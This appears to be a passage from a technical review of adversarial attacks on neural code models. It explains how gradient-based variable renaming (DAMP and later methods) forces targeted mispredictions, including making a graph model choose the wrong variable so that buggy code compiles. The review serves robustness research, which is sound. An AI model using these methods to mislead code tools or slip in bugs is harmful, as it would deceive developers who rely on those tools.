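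A local variable can still matter when little else in the code is informative. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, give an example in which Qwen2.5-Coder correctly described a snippet as computing a final price from a ratio. After they renamed `price` to `efg`, it described the code as retrieving a random parameter. They chose the example to motivate their method, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

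Le and colleagues tested four more recent models. Without the original names, GPT-4o lost 29 points on summaries of whole Python classes, Llama 4 Maverick lost 20, Qwen3-Coder 15 and DeepSeek V3 11. With the original names, all four had scored between 86 and 88 out of 100, so those scores gave almost no indication of how much each model would lose. On summaries of single methods, GPT-4o lost 21 points and the others between 4 and 8. On competitive-programming solutions, where names carry little information anyway, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 lost about 5 points each and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly.

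### Has the dependence on names shrunk?

It probably has for summaries, judging by the gap between large and small models in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but the newest models in the summarisation tests are from 2024 and 2025. None of these tests repeats the code2seq experiment, in which a single local variable changes and the function's name is hidden.

For newer models, the evidence comes from related tasks. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr asked models to predict programs' output after replacing every identifier with one drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, favouring common names. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%, so a frontier model can follow a program almost perfectly even when its names are irrelevant. The accuracy of an open 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 fell from 67.8%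 to 61.3%.

GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by about 23 points in the same test, but this isn't strong evidence that the model depends heavily on names, because other changes hurt it about as much. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount when Spiess and colleagues rewrote the syntax and left the names alone, and from 99.1% to 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. One possible explanation is that the model had partly memorised the benchmark, so any departure from the familiar version lowered its accuracy.

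Le and colleagues found direct signs of such recall in older models. They gave the models familiar programs with new inputs and counted how often the models answered with the output for the old input. On competitive-programming problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with visually confusing names and twice with misleading ones. The original names apparently helped the model retrieve an answer it had seen before. Removing names can therefore lower a score by blocking recall, even if the model reasons about the code as well as before.

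Scoring can also create an apparent dependence on names. Some tasks in *ALIAS*, the TLA+ benchmark, require a name that the model cannot see. Claude Opus 4.8 could sometimes guess a conventional name but not an arbitrary replacement, so renaming lowered its pass rate on 64 such tasks from 12.5% to zero when the grade depended on the name. When the grade depended on the specification's behaviour instead, the pass rate fell from 22.8% to 20.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

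Models still clearly depend on names in code search, where they must find the function that matches a description. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark of C and C++ code, includes versions that replace identifiers with neutral placeholders or random strings. Every model did substantially worse without the original names, including specialised ones such as Voyage-code-3. Among the open models, performance fell least for OASIS, whose training included data meant to improve robustness.

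Misleading names still cause errors in models that reason at length before answering. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), a study of obfuscated code, found that reasoning models make more high-confidence errors when names are misleading. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when asked to make deliberately obscured code readable again.

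## How do gradient-based attacks choose a new name?

A gradient-based attack estimates in one calculation how the model's loss would respond to every name in its vocabulary, then runs the model only on the few names that look most damaging. Trying every name would be the surest way to find the most damaging one, but for code2vec that would take about 1.3 million runs to attack a single variable.

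In 2019, Yefet and colleagues published a gradient-based attack on models of Java and C# code, which they believed was the first for high-level code. They named it DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. The main difficulty is that names are discrete, so an attack cannot change one by a small amount.

### Why a name needs a one-hot vector

An image is a grid of numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with the brightness of each pixel, and then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

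A name enters the network as an index, the number of its row in the embedding table. If `array` is row 812, row 813 holds an unrelated name and there is no row 812.5. The loss changes only when the index moves from one whole number to the next, so its derivative with respect to the index is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to choose a new name.

DAMP replaces the index with a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per name in the vocabulary, where the current name has a 1 and all the others have a 0. If v is this vector and Eⱼ is the embedding of name j, then the variable's embedding is

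e = Σⱼ vⱼ Eⱼ

With a single 1 in v, the sum just returns the current name's embedding, as a table lookup would. Neural-network code normally does the lookup, which is faster. But the sum also makes sense when the entries of v are fractions, so the loss J has a derivative with respect to each entry. By the chain rule,

∂J/∂vⱼ = Eⱼ · ∇ₑJ

where ∇ₑJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding. This number estimates how the loss would change if the variable's name became slightly more like name j. The expensive part, ∇ₑJ, needs only one pass through the network, and a dot product for each name does the rest. All occurrences of a variable share one vector v, so the estimate takes account of every place where the new name would appear.

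### The targeted and untargeted steps

DAMP keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and adjusts v. For a targeted attack, the step is

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y_bad)

Here c is the method, y_bad is the label the attacker wants, and η is the step size. DAMP computes the loss as if y_bad were the correct answer, so lowering the loss makes the model more likely to predict y_bad.

For an untargeted attack, the step uses the correct label y and goes uphill:

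v′ = v + η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y)

This raises the loss on the correct answer without favouring any particular wrong one.

After either step, v′ is a mixture of names, which can't be written in code. DAMP therefore renames the variable to the name with the largest entry in v′ (the argmax).

### An example with four candidate names

Consider a toy model that labels every method either "sum" or "get". It reads one variable, whose embedding is (x, y), and squashes the entries with tanh as code2vec does. It then computes

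m = 2·tanh(y) − 2·tanh(x) − 0.5

where the −0.5 stands for the rest of the method. The probability of "get" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss for the target "get" is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

The variable is called `total`, and its embedding is (1, 0). This makes m −2.02, so "get" has a probability of 0.12 and the model predicts "sum". The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (0.74, −1.77), so decreasing x would help the attacker, and increasing y would help more. The table shows the four candidate names, the dot product of each name's embedding with the gradient, and the probability of "get" after the variable is given that name.

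| Name | Embedding | Gradient entry | Probability of "get" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` (current) | (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| `answer` | (2, 3) | −3.83 | 0.39 |
| `index` | (−1, 1) | −2.51 | 0.93 |
| `count` | (2, 1) | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| `result` | (1, −1) | 2.51 | 0.03 |

With η = 1, the vector v = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes v′ = (0.26, 3.83, 2.51, 0.29, −2.51), whose largest entry corresponds to `answer`. Renaming the variable to `answer` raises the probability of "get" only to 0.39, so the model still predicts "sum". Renaming it to `index`, the second choice, does change the prediction.

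The ranking goes wrong because DAMP assumes that the gradient measured at `total` stays constant. Under that assumption, a y of 3 looks three times as good as a y of 1, but after tanh the two values are 0.995 and 0.76.

The step size also matters. With η = 0.1, the entry for `total` is 0.93 and the entry for `answer` is 0.38, so the argmax returns the old name. Elsewhere in their paper, Yefet and colleagues describe taking the argmax of the gradient itself, which avoids this problem because it leaves out the old name's starting value.

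The toy model has two labels, so moving away from "sum" is the same as moving towards "get", and both kinds of attack rank the names identically. code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so the rankings can differ.

An attack can also find a real name by moving the embedding along the gradient and taking the name whose embedding is nearest to the new point. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) lists this as one of two main families of white-box attack on code models. Yefet and colleagues point out that the nearest name need not be the best step, but the toy model shows that the argmax isn't guaranteed to be the best either. Moving `total` by one full step there gives (0.26, 1.77), and the nearest name to that point is `index`, the name that works. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat the length of an embedding. A dot product grows with length,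 so DAMP's rule favours names with long embeddings, while the nearest-neighbour rule skips names that lie too far from the new point.

### Searching by width and depth

The first choice can fail, so DAMP runs the model on its candidate names and searches further if none of them works. The search's width is the number of top-ranked names it tries at each step, and its depth is the number of steps. After a failed step, DAMP computes a new gradient with the new name in place and continues from there.

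In the toy model, a search with a width of 2 finds `index` at the first step. A search with a width of 1 and a depth of 2 also finds it, because the gradient at `answer` is about (0.09, −0.01), which makes `index` the best next name.

Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set the search's width and depth to 2. One search then runs the model on at most six new names, two after the first step and four after the second, and takes no more than a few seconds. The paper allows any name in code2vec's vocabulary as a replacement, but their released code limits the attacker to 100,000 of the 1.3 million names by default.

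The search can fail because gradient steps on a neural network's loss may lead to a dead end, or because, for some methods and targets, there may be no name that forces the chosen label. DAMP counts the attack as a failure once the search reaches the maximum depth.

### Results against random names

Yefet and colleagues attacked the code2vec model that its creators had trained on Java-large. They used only test methods that the model had named correctly and that had at least one local variable or parameter. They report the percentage of these predictions that stay correct after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

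After DAMP's untargeted renaming, 6.0% of the correct predictions stayed correct. With random names from the training vocabulary and the same number of tries, 34.1% did. The gradient helps a great deal, but a few random guesses were enough to change about two-thirds of the predictions.

Rabin and colleagues found that one renaming to a name like `var0` spoiled 17% of code2vec's correct predictions on Java-large. If each of six tries independently had that chance of success, 33% of the predictions would remain correct, which is close to the figure for random names. The close match is partly luck, since random names differ from names like `var0` and tries on the same method are not independent. But it shows how much of an attack's success can come from repeated attempts, and why a baseline needs as many tries as the attack.

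Yefet and colleagues also used DAMP to name an unused variable added at the end of the method, leaving all existing names unchanged. code2vec kept 21.8% of its correct predictions under this attack, compared with 54.9% when the added variable had a random name. Renaming an existing variable works better, probably because it usually occurs several times, while the unused one occurs once.

### Forcing a particular label

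For targeted attacks, Yefet and colleagues randomly chose ten target labels from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. As a simple comparison, they also renamed the variable to the target label itself or to one of the names with the closest embeddings. The table gives the percentage of methods for which each attack produced exactly the target label.

| Target label | DAMP | Using the label as the name |
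|---|---|---|
| mergeFrom | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| init | 51.6% | 15.5% |
| run | 48.5% | 4.9% |
| load | 44.4% | 13.3% |
| remove | 36.9% | 15.1% |
| add | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| value | 23.3% | 0.2% |
| size | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| isEmpty | 21.0% | 11.4% |
| clear | 17.2% | 10.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 89%" for targeted attacks, which is the result for mergeFrom alone. The average over the ten labels is about 39%. A baseline that uses only counts from the training code beat DAMP on four of the ten labels.

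Using the label as a variable name works poorly because code2vec, like code2seq, has no built-in link between a word in the method body and the same word in its output. Variables called `size` occur in methods of every kind, so training creates only a weak link between that variable name and the method name `size`.

DAMP often chooses names that seem to belong to one particular project. In the sorting method that code2vec labelled "contains" after `array` was renamed to `ttypes`, renaming it to `mstyleids` instead gives "get" with a probability of 99.99%, and `possiblematches` gives "indexOf" at 86.99%. Some choices have an understandable connection to the target. In a method that counts how often a string occurs in a list, renaming the list to `orderedlist` produces "sort", though only at 51.55%, and renaming the string to `thisentry` produces "contains" at 99.99%. A person could have guessed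 `orderedlist` but would be unlikely to find `mstyleids` without the gradient.

These names rarely work on more than one method, so the attacker usually has to repeat the search for each method. The few exceptions include an unused variable called `introsorter`, which changed the label of several methods to "sort" with a probability of 100%.

### Weaker results on graph networks

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph networks, a GGNN and a variant called GNN-FiLM, on a different task. Given a C# file with one variable use blanked out, the models must choose the right variable from a handful of candidates of a suitable type. DAMP may rename only a variable that is neither the correct answer nor the wrong answer the attack is meant to produce.

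In one example, the GGNN correctly fills the blank in a method called Equals with DestinationType. When DAMP renames a local variable in another method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, the model chooses SourceType instead. Both fields have the same type, so a program completed this way would compile but contain a bug.

These networks build a name's vector from its characters, so DAMP takes the gradient with respect to each character instead of the whole name. The new name is therefore a string of random-looking letters. The baseline changes characters at random, with the same number of tries. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions that stayed correct after the renaming.

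| Model and attack | Random characters | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| GGNN, untargeted | 96.2% | 58.0% |
| GGNN, targeted | 97.8% | 69.0% |
| GNN-FiLM, untargeted | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| GNN-FiLM, targeted | 96.2% | 87.6% |

DAMP broke far fewer predictions on these graph models than on code2vec, even though it took up to three steps against the GGNN and ten against GNN-FiLM. But the gradient made a larger relative difference, raising the untargeted success rate from 4% to 42% on the GGNN, compared with 66% to 94% on code2vec.

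Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons for code2vec's weakness: it is shallower than the graph networks, it has about 350 million parameters while they have a few million, and it chooses among some 200,000 labels instead of two to five. Their experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because the task, the programming language and the treatment of names all differ between the models. Rabin and colleagues compared the architectures on a single task, naming Java methods, and also found that a GGNN lost fewer of its correct predictions after an ordinary renaming than code2vec or code2seq.

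### Programs with holes

DAMP makes one edit, either a renaming or an unused declaration. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted an attacker who could choose from a wider range of edits. In a 2020 paper, published at the software-engineering conference SANER in 2022, they split each edit into two parts. A transformation first changes the program's text and leaves a hole wherever the attacker can choose a word. A gradient step then fills the holes.

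For example, renaming `total` in a summing method first produces

```java
int ▢ = 0;
for (int number : numbers) {
    ▢ += number;
}
return ▢;
```

where every ▢ must receive the same word. Inserting a print statement leaves a hole in the text to print. A boolean constant such as `true` becomes a comparison of a hole with itself. There are eight transformations:

- renaming a local variable, a parameter or a field
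- replacing a boolean constant
- inserting a print statement
- inserting dead code, which never runs
- inserting a try-catch block, Java's construct for handling errors
- unrolling a while loop once

To fill a hole, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use gradient ascent on the loss for the correct name, as in DAMP's untargeted attack, but with a width and depth of 1. The attack therefore takes one step and tries only one candidate, even if that candidate fails.

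The effect was measured on a code2seq model trained on Java-small, using subtoken F1 over the test set. The results for inserted statements come from Springer and colleagues, who reprinted them for comparison.

| Edit | Subtoken F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 41.4 |
| One local variable renamed, random name | 41.4 |
| One local variable renamed, gradient | 38.9 |
| Try-catch block inserted, gradient | 33.6 |
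| Print statement inserted, gradient | 31.2 |
| All eight transformations available, random words | 29.5 |
| All eight transformations available, gradient | 24.6 |

Changing one local variable to a gradient-chosen name lowered the model's score by 2.5 points, while a random name did not lower it. In the last two rows, the attacker keeps whichever transformation hurts most on each method, so the fall of 16.8 points to 24.6 is weak evidence about renaming. With random words in the holes, the score still falls by about 12 points because of the edits themselves and the attacker's freedom to pick the worst one. Using the gradient to choose the words lowers the score by about 5 more points.

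The 2.5-point loss in F1 isn't directly comparable with the 94% of correct predictions that DAMP broke, because the two experiments measure different things. DAMP's figure covers only predictions that were correct before the attack, and any change to the label counts as a success. The F1 score covers the whole test set, where many predictions were already wrong, and it gives partial credit when some subtokens survive. A renaming can also turn a wrong prediction into a right one, which offsets some of the damage. The zero loss for a random name is therefore an average, and it is compatible with Rabin and colleagues' finding that ordinary renamings change about half of code2seq's predictions.

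The score covers all the Java-small test methods, but only about 70% of them have a local variable to rename, so the loss on methods the attack could change was probably nearer 3.5 points. The attack was also weaker than DAMP by design, since it made only one attempt, on a randomly chosen variable.

Yefet and colleagues describe this work as not using gradients. They are probably referring to its first version, from February 2020, since the June 2020 version fills its holes by gradient ascent. In the final paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also test a simpler model that reads code as a plain sequence of words. They report that code2seq has surprising weaknesses that the simpler model lacks, although code2seq was the more advanced architecture at the time.

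### Choosing where to edit

In a method with ten variables, an attack that picks one at random may choose one that hardly affects the prediction, and then even the best replacement name will fail. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) choose where to make a change and which word to use by solving a single optimisation problem.

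They write a program P as a sequence of words, each a one-hot vector. A second vector z has a 1 at each position to be changed and a 0 elsewhere, and u holds a proposed new word for every position. The altered program is

P′ = (1 − z)·P + z·u

Where z is 0, the original word stays, and where z is 1, the word from u replaces it. The attacker may change at most k sites, where a site is either a variable and all its occurrences or a point where a new statement could go. In an example from Srikant and colleagues, a function called foo sets b = 0 and r = b + 5, so it has two variables to rename and three points for a print statement. Renaming b to `world` and adding `print("set")` changes the predicted name from "foo" to "delete".

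Finding the best z and u directly would mean trying a huge number of combinations. Srikant and colleagues instead let the entries of z and u take any value between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient for several steps, moving back to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints after each one. They then treat the final fractions as probabilities and sample a site and a word from them. DAMP also uses fractional vectors, but it converts back to a real name after every step.

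This optimisation can be joint, updating z and u together, or alternating, fixing one while improving the other in turn. An alternating round takes twice as much computation as a joint one, but the alternating version needed only 3 rounds, compared with about 10 for the joint version, and usually found better attacks.

The loss of these models is jagged, so the slope at one point may reflect only a small local bump. Smoothing replaces the loss at each point with its average over small random shifts, so that the gradient follows the broader trend. Srikant and colleagues average over 10 shifts and apply them only to u, because smoothing u gave most of the benefit.

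A Python method from their paper shows the effect. It copies its arguments onto an object as attributes:

```python
def __call__(self, *a, **ka):
    for key, value in dict(*a, **ka).items(): setattr(self, key, value)
    return self
```

Before any renaming, the model correctly predicts "call". Renaming a randomly picked variable, `key`, to `save` does not change the prediction. When the attack optimises which variable to rename, it picks `a`, but renaming it to `copies` does not change the prediction either. With smoothing, the attack renames `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicts "create".

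### What site selection and smoothing add

Srikant and colleagues tested their attack on a seq2seq model, which reads a function as a sequence of words and writes its name one subtoken at a time. They used 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly. Their success rate is the percentage of correct output subtokens that the attack makes wrong. Changing one subtoken of a three-subtoken name counts as one success out of three, so these rates are not directly comparable with DAMP's. The table gives the rates when the attacker may change one site.

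| Attack on one site | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Random site, random word | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random site, word chosen by gradient | 19.87% | 22.93% |
| Both chosen by gradient | 23.16% | 25.95% |
| Both chosen by gradient, with smoothing | 30.25% | 29.08% |

The second row is the attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and the last two rows use the alternating optimiser. The "52% improvement" in the abstract is the relative gain from 19.87 to 30.25 on Python. Smoothing accounts for about two-thirds of that gain and site selection for the rest, although the paper presents site selection as its central idea. On Java the two contribute about equally.

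With five sites, the success rate rose from 37.50% for the earlier attack to 51.68% on Python, and from 33.16% to 40.53% on Java. Selecting the sites without smoothing added only a quarter of a percentage point on Java, possibly because five random picks already reach most of the places that matter in a typical method. Allowing 20 sites on Python raised the rate only to about 60%, so most successful attacks need only a few edits.

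The zeros in the first row are surprising. Srikant and colleagues conclude from them that a random transformation has little effect, but Rabin and colleagues' plain renamings spoiled between a quarter and a third of code2seq's correct predictions. The seq2seq model would have to be remarkably stable for random edits to change no subtokens across thousands of functions, yet a single well-chosen word breaks almost a third of its subtokens. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that random renaming is harmless, though the ranking of the three gradient attacks doesn't depend on them.

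None of these figures measures the effect of renaming local variables alone. The attacker can use six of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight transformations, all except the try-catch block and the unrolled loop, and the optimiser selects which to apply. Without print statements, the success rate of the best attack on Python fell from 30.25% to 26.46%. When Srikant and colleagues trained the model with placeholders in place of all variable and parameter names, the rate was 31.43%, slightly above the original 30.25%. The model's vulnerability to this mixture of edits therefore doesn't seem to depend on what it learned from variable names. The paper doesn't test an attack limited to renaming locals, so it doesn't show how much site selection and smoothing help with that edit.

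### Access to the model

All of these attacks need the model's parameters or a good substitute, such as an imitation trained on the model's outputs. Yefet and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has one of these, but their experiments give little support for using a substitute. They found no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to the GGNN. An imitation might resemble its target more closely than two separately trained architectures resemble each other, but they did not test one.

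*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) builds its framework, CARROT, around another optimisation-based attack. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) does not use gradients, on the grounds that an attacker cannot access the parameters of a model running on someone else's server.

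## Why does a subtoken's frequency in training code predict its influence?

A gradient-based attack usually has to start again for every method. Springer and colleagues used the link between embedding norm and frequency to find subtokens that would make good replacements in any method.

### Norm and frequency in code2seq

In all four code2seq models that Springer and colleagues trained, rare subtokens have short embeddings. Embeddings get longer as frequency rises, then shorter again for the most common subtokens. In Java-large, subtoken counts range from fewer than 150 to more than 100 million, and get, set, string and void are near the top of that range and have short embeddings.

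Springer and colleagues also measured how far each subtoken's embedding had moved from its random starting value. About 90% of the vectors moved less than 0.05. The other 10% moved much further and ended up longer, and their subtokens occurred more often in the training data. The Java-small model has 71,766 subtokens, so training substantially changed the embeddings of only about 7,000.

### Why rare subtokens keep short embeddings

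If no method in a training batch contains a subtoken, the loss doesn't depend on that subtoken's embedding, so the gradient is zero and the embedding doesn't change.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, a paper from Apple on language models, put a limit on how much training signal an embedding can receive. Let f be a token's share of the training text, n the number of tokens in each batch, τ the number of training steps, and G² the largest squared gradient that one token can produce. Then the expected sum of the embedding's squared gradients is at most

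τ · f · n · G²

so a token that is a thousand times rarer has a limit a thousand times lower. Jaiswal and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, but the argument rests mainly on the fact that an embedding receives no gradient when its token is absent. That is also true of the table in which code2seq looks up the subtokens of a method's body.

The vectors that a model uses to score its possible outputs are updated even when their tokens are absent. For each output token i, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's score is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Each training step therefore pushes an absent token's score down slightly, as Kar (2026) explains in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. code2seq keeps separate input and output tables, and a renamed variable enters through the input table,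 so its input vector doesn't get these updates.

This explains why some embeddings stay near their starting point, but not why others grow. Evidence on growth comes from word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns word embeddings by predicting a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) edited a 482-million-word Wikipedia corpus before training word2vec on it. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as `squad` with an invented word, SQUAD_1, SQUAD_2 and so on, choosing at random so that each invented word was about half as frequent as the one before. These words appeared in the same kinds of sentence, so they differed only in frequency. The more frequent ones had longer vectors.

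Wilson and Schakel also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, through the text at random and split it up in the same way. Its vectors were about 2.5 long at every frequency, so frequency alone doesn't lengthen a vector. The word also has to occur in contexts that have something in common.

### Why the commonest subtokens have short embeddings too

In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept the frequency constant and varied the contexts. They made seven versions of a word and placed between 0% and 100% of each version's occurrences at random in unrelated text. The vector's length fell roughly linearly as the share of random occurrences grew.

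Both effects are visible in ordinary text. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015), Schakel and Wilson trained word2vec on about 29,000 abstracts of physics papers. Vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. The names of the months, which the abstracts mostly use to date a conference, show the rise, from a length of 3.83 for a month that occurs 11 times to 5.95 for `june`, which occurs 73 times. The exception is `may`, which occurs 2,229 times but has a length of only 2.23 because it is usually a verb. `the` occurs 257,866 times and has a length of 1.49.

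Schakel and Wilson explain the fall in vector length as an averaging effect. Each context moves a word's vector in its own direction, and the average of vectors that point in many directions is short. The same could happen to `get` in code2seq, because it occurs in many kinds of methods, and different methods push its embedding towards different names.

A later theory connects length to information. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, measure how much the presence of a word w changes the probabilities of the words around it:

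KL(w) = Σ p(w′ | w) log [ p(w′ | w) / p(w′) ]

Here p(w′) is the overall frequency of a neighbouring word w′, and p(w′ | w) is its frequency near w. The sum is zero if knowing w doesn't help predict its neighbours. Oyama and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained word2vec model that predicts a word's neighbours, the squared norm is approximately 2·KL(w) once the vectors have been centred and rescaled. Without that adjustment, the squared norm was still nearly proportional to KL(w). In their corpus, `the`, `in` and `and` each have a KL of 0.04, while `dicrostonyx`, a genus of lemmings, has 10.31.

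A similar quantity for code would measure how much a subtoken in the body changes the probabilities of the method's name. It has a simple upper limit. Suppose that a share q of all methods contain the subtoken s. The methods that have a given name and also contain s can't outnumber all the methods with that name, so

p(name | s) ≤ p(name) / q

and the information that s gives about the name is therefore at most log₂(1/q) bits. A subtoken found in 90% of methods can supply at most 0.15 bits, however well the model learns it. One found in a thousandth of methods could supply up to 10 bits. Neither Oyama and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues make this calculation, but it makes precise the latter's remark that get and string are too common to be useful for classification.

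Rare subtokens can be very informative, but code2seq sees them too seldom to learn what they indicate. Very common subtokens appear often enough but carry little information. The longest embeddings would then belong to subtokens that are both informative and frequent enough for the model to learn from.

The analogy has limits. Oyama and colleagues assume that training has reached its optimum, which is far from true for 90% of code2seq's subtokens. They extend the theory to the final layers of other networks, but not to input tables like code2seq's. They also found that much of the high KL of rare words is sampling error, because a word seen only ten times will seem to have distinctive neighbours by chance.

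### From a long embedding to a changed prediction

Springer and colleagues show by experiment that subtokens with long embeddings make effective replacements in code2seq. A short calculation, which is not from their paper, suggests why.

Let e be the variable's current embedding, E(w) the embedding of a candidate name w, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. For a small change, the loss J changes by approximately

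J(E(w)) − J(e) ≈ E(w)·g − e·g

The term e·g is the same for every candidate, since it reflects the removal of the old name. The candidates differ only in E(w)·g, which is the number that DAMP uses to rank them. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, then

E(w)·g = ‖E(w)‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

and because a cosine lies between −1 and 1,

|E(w)·g| ≤ ‖E(w)‖ ‖g‖

The double bars stand for the L2 norm. The gradient g depends on the method and the variable, but ‖E(w)‖ depends only on the subtoken. If ‖g‖ is 2, a subtoken whose embedding has length 0.5 can change the estimated loss by at most 1, while one whose embedding has length 5 can change it by up to 10. An attacker can therefore discard subtokens with short embeddings without looking at any method. Repeating a subtoken five times raises the limit fivefold.

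The effect also depends on the embedding's direction, which the calculation leaves open. A long embedding at right angles to g has no first-order effect, and one that points opposite to g lowers the loss. In 128 dimensions, the size code2vec uses, a random direction typically has a cosine with g of about 0.09, positive or negative. A name with a long, randomly oriented embedding therefore usually has about a tenth of the maximum first-order effect, and it helps the model as often as it hurts.

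Yet random long names do lower code2seq's F1, probably through effects that the first-order estimate ignores. A method has only one right name among thousands of wrong ones, so a large enough move in almost any direction is likely to end at a wrong one. This would work only for untargeted attacks, because a targeted attack needs a particular direction. Springer and colleagues obtain that direction by using the wanted subtoken as the variable's name.

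The estimate is also least reliable for the longest vectors, which is why the top-ranked name failed in the toy model of DAMP.

### A model in which length does not help

Springer and colleagues also attacked a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions. Its embedding norms rise and fall with subtoken frequency in the same way, but subtokens with high-norm embeddings were no better at misleading it than random ones.

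This is the most important evidence against a general link between frequency and influence. The inequality above holds for any network with a gradient, including the BiLSTM, but it only sets a maximum. The BiLSTM's behaviour must depend on the direction of the embeddings or on how the network processes large inputs.

Springer and colleagues suspect that influential subtoken embeddings grow even longer because code2seq adds subtoken embeddings together. They did not test this, and they concede that they have "not yet uncovered the whole story". Another possibility is that the difference arises when the model runs. In code2seq, a long name vector can outweigh the other inputs to the tanh, whereas a BiLSTM reads tokens one at a time through gates that limit how much each can change its memory.

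In 2020, Springer and colleagues expected the approach to extend to models of natural language, because words and code tokens have similarly uneven frequencies. The BiLSTM result shows that uneven frequencies, even with the same pattern of norms, are not enough for the approach to work.

### Norms in Transformer language models

Language models usually have one embedding table for reading tokens and another for predicting them, though some use one table for both. The relation between an embedding's norm and its token's frequency depends on the table and on how long the model has trained.

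*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of the open model OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training, one with separate input and output embedding tables and one with a single shared table. In both the output table and the shared table, the embedding norm follows the code2seq pattern, rising with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then falling. The separate input table has almost no such pattern. Nearly all its norms are between 0.8 and 1.0 because its embeddings had hardly moved during training. The resemblance to code2seq is therefore weaker than it first looks, since only the input table corresponds to the one an attacker exploits there.

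With more training, input norms do follow frequency. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the average norm in a 1-billion-parameter model rose steadily from the rarest group of tokens to the most common. But they averaged over ten large groups, which would have hidden short vectors for a few dozen very common words. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the input norm in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7 tracks a token's count in the training data across ten orders of magnitude.

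Unlike in code2seq, the embeddings of rare tokens don't stay fixed in these models. Many language models use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the norms of rare tokens declined as training went on. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that after the early phase of training, the embeddings of rare tokens in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models moved more than those of frequent ones. One reason may be that few tokens are rare in absolute terms. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a token in their rarest group still appears about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text.

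The relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector can even reverse. In GPT-2, which uses the same embedding table for input and output, many of the tokens with the longest vectors are rare, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

### Short embeddings that still derail a model

Land and Bartolo found that barely trained tokens can cause problems in language models, so a short embedding doesn't imply little influence. They searched for such tokens by their embeddings, then prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability above 1%. Every model they tested had confirmed tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

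Many under-trained tokens look like pieces of identifiers, such as `ForCanBeConverted` and `useRalative`. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many such tokens, inventing content or repeating text. For StarCoder2, a model trained on code, Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens to a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be.

The design of Transformers may explain why short embeddings protect them less. In the LLaMA family, each layer first rescales its input to a standard size. A very short embedding therefore enters the first attention layer as strongly as a long one, even though training has barely shaped its direction. code2seq has no such step, so a short embedding remains a weak signal. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

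### Rare words in attacks on text classifiers

Attacks on models that classify English text also seem to contradict the code2seq result. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, studied attacks that swap words in film reviews for synonyms to make a model misjudge the sentiment. Against RoBERTa, a Transformer, one strong attack replaced words with others about 12 times rarer in the training data. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that four automated attacks also tended to choose rarer words, as did people who wrote such examples by hand, though less strongly.

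But this drop in frequency doesn't show that rare words are more powerful. When Mozes and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms, the replacements were about 67 times rarer than the originals, an even bigger drop. Synonyms of common words are rarer on average, and the strong attack chose relatively frequent ones from those available. Allowing only equally frequent substitutes made the attacks much weaker, but it also left fewer candidates. An attacker who renames a local variable doesn't need a synonym and can choose from almost the whole vocabulary.

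## How does an attack choose names from corpus counts alone?

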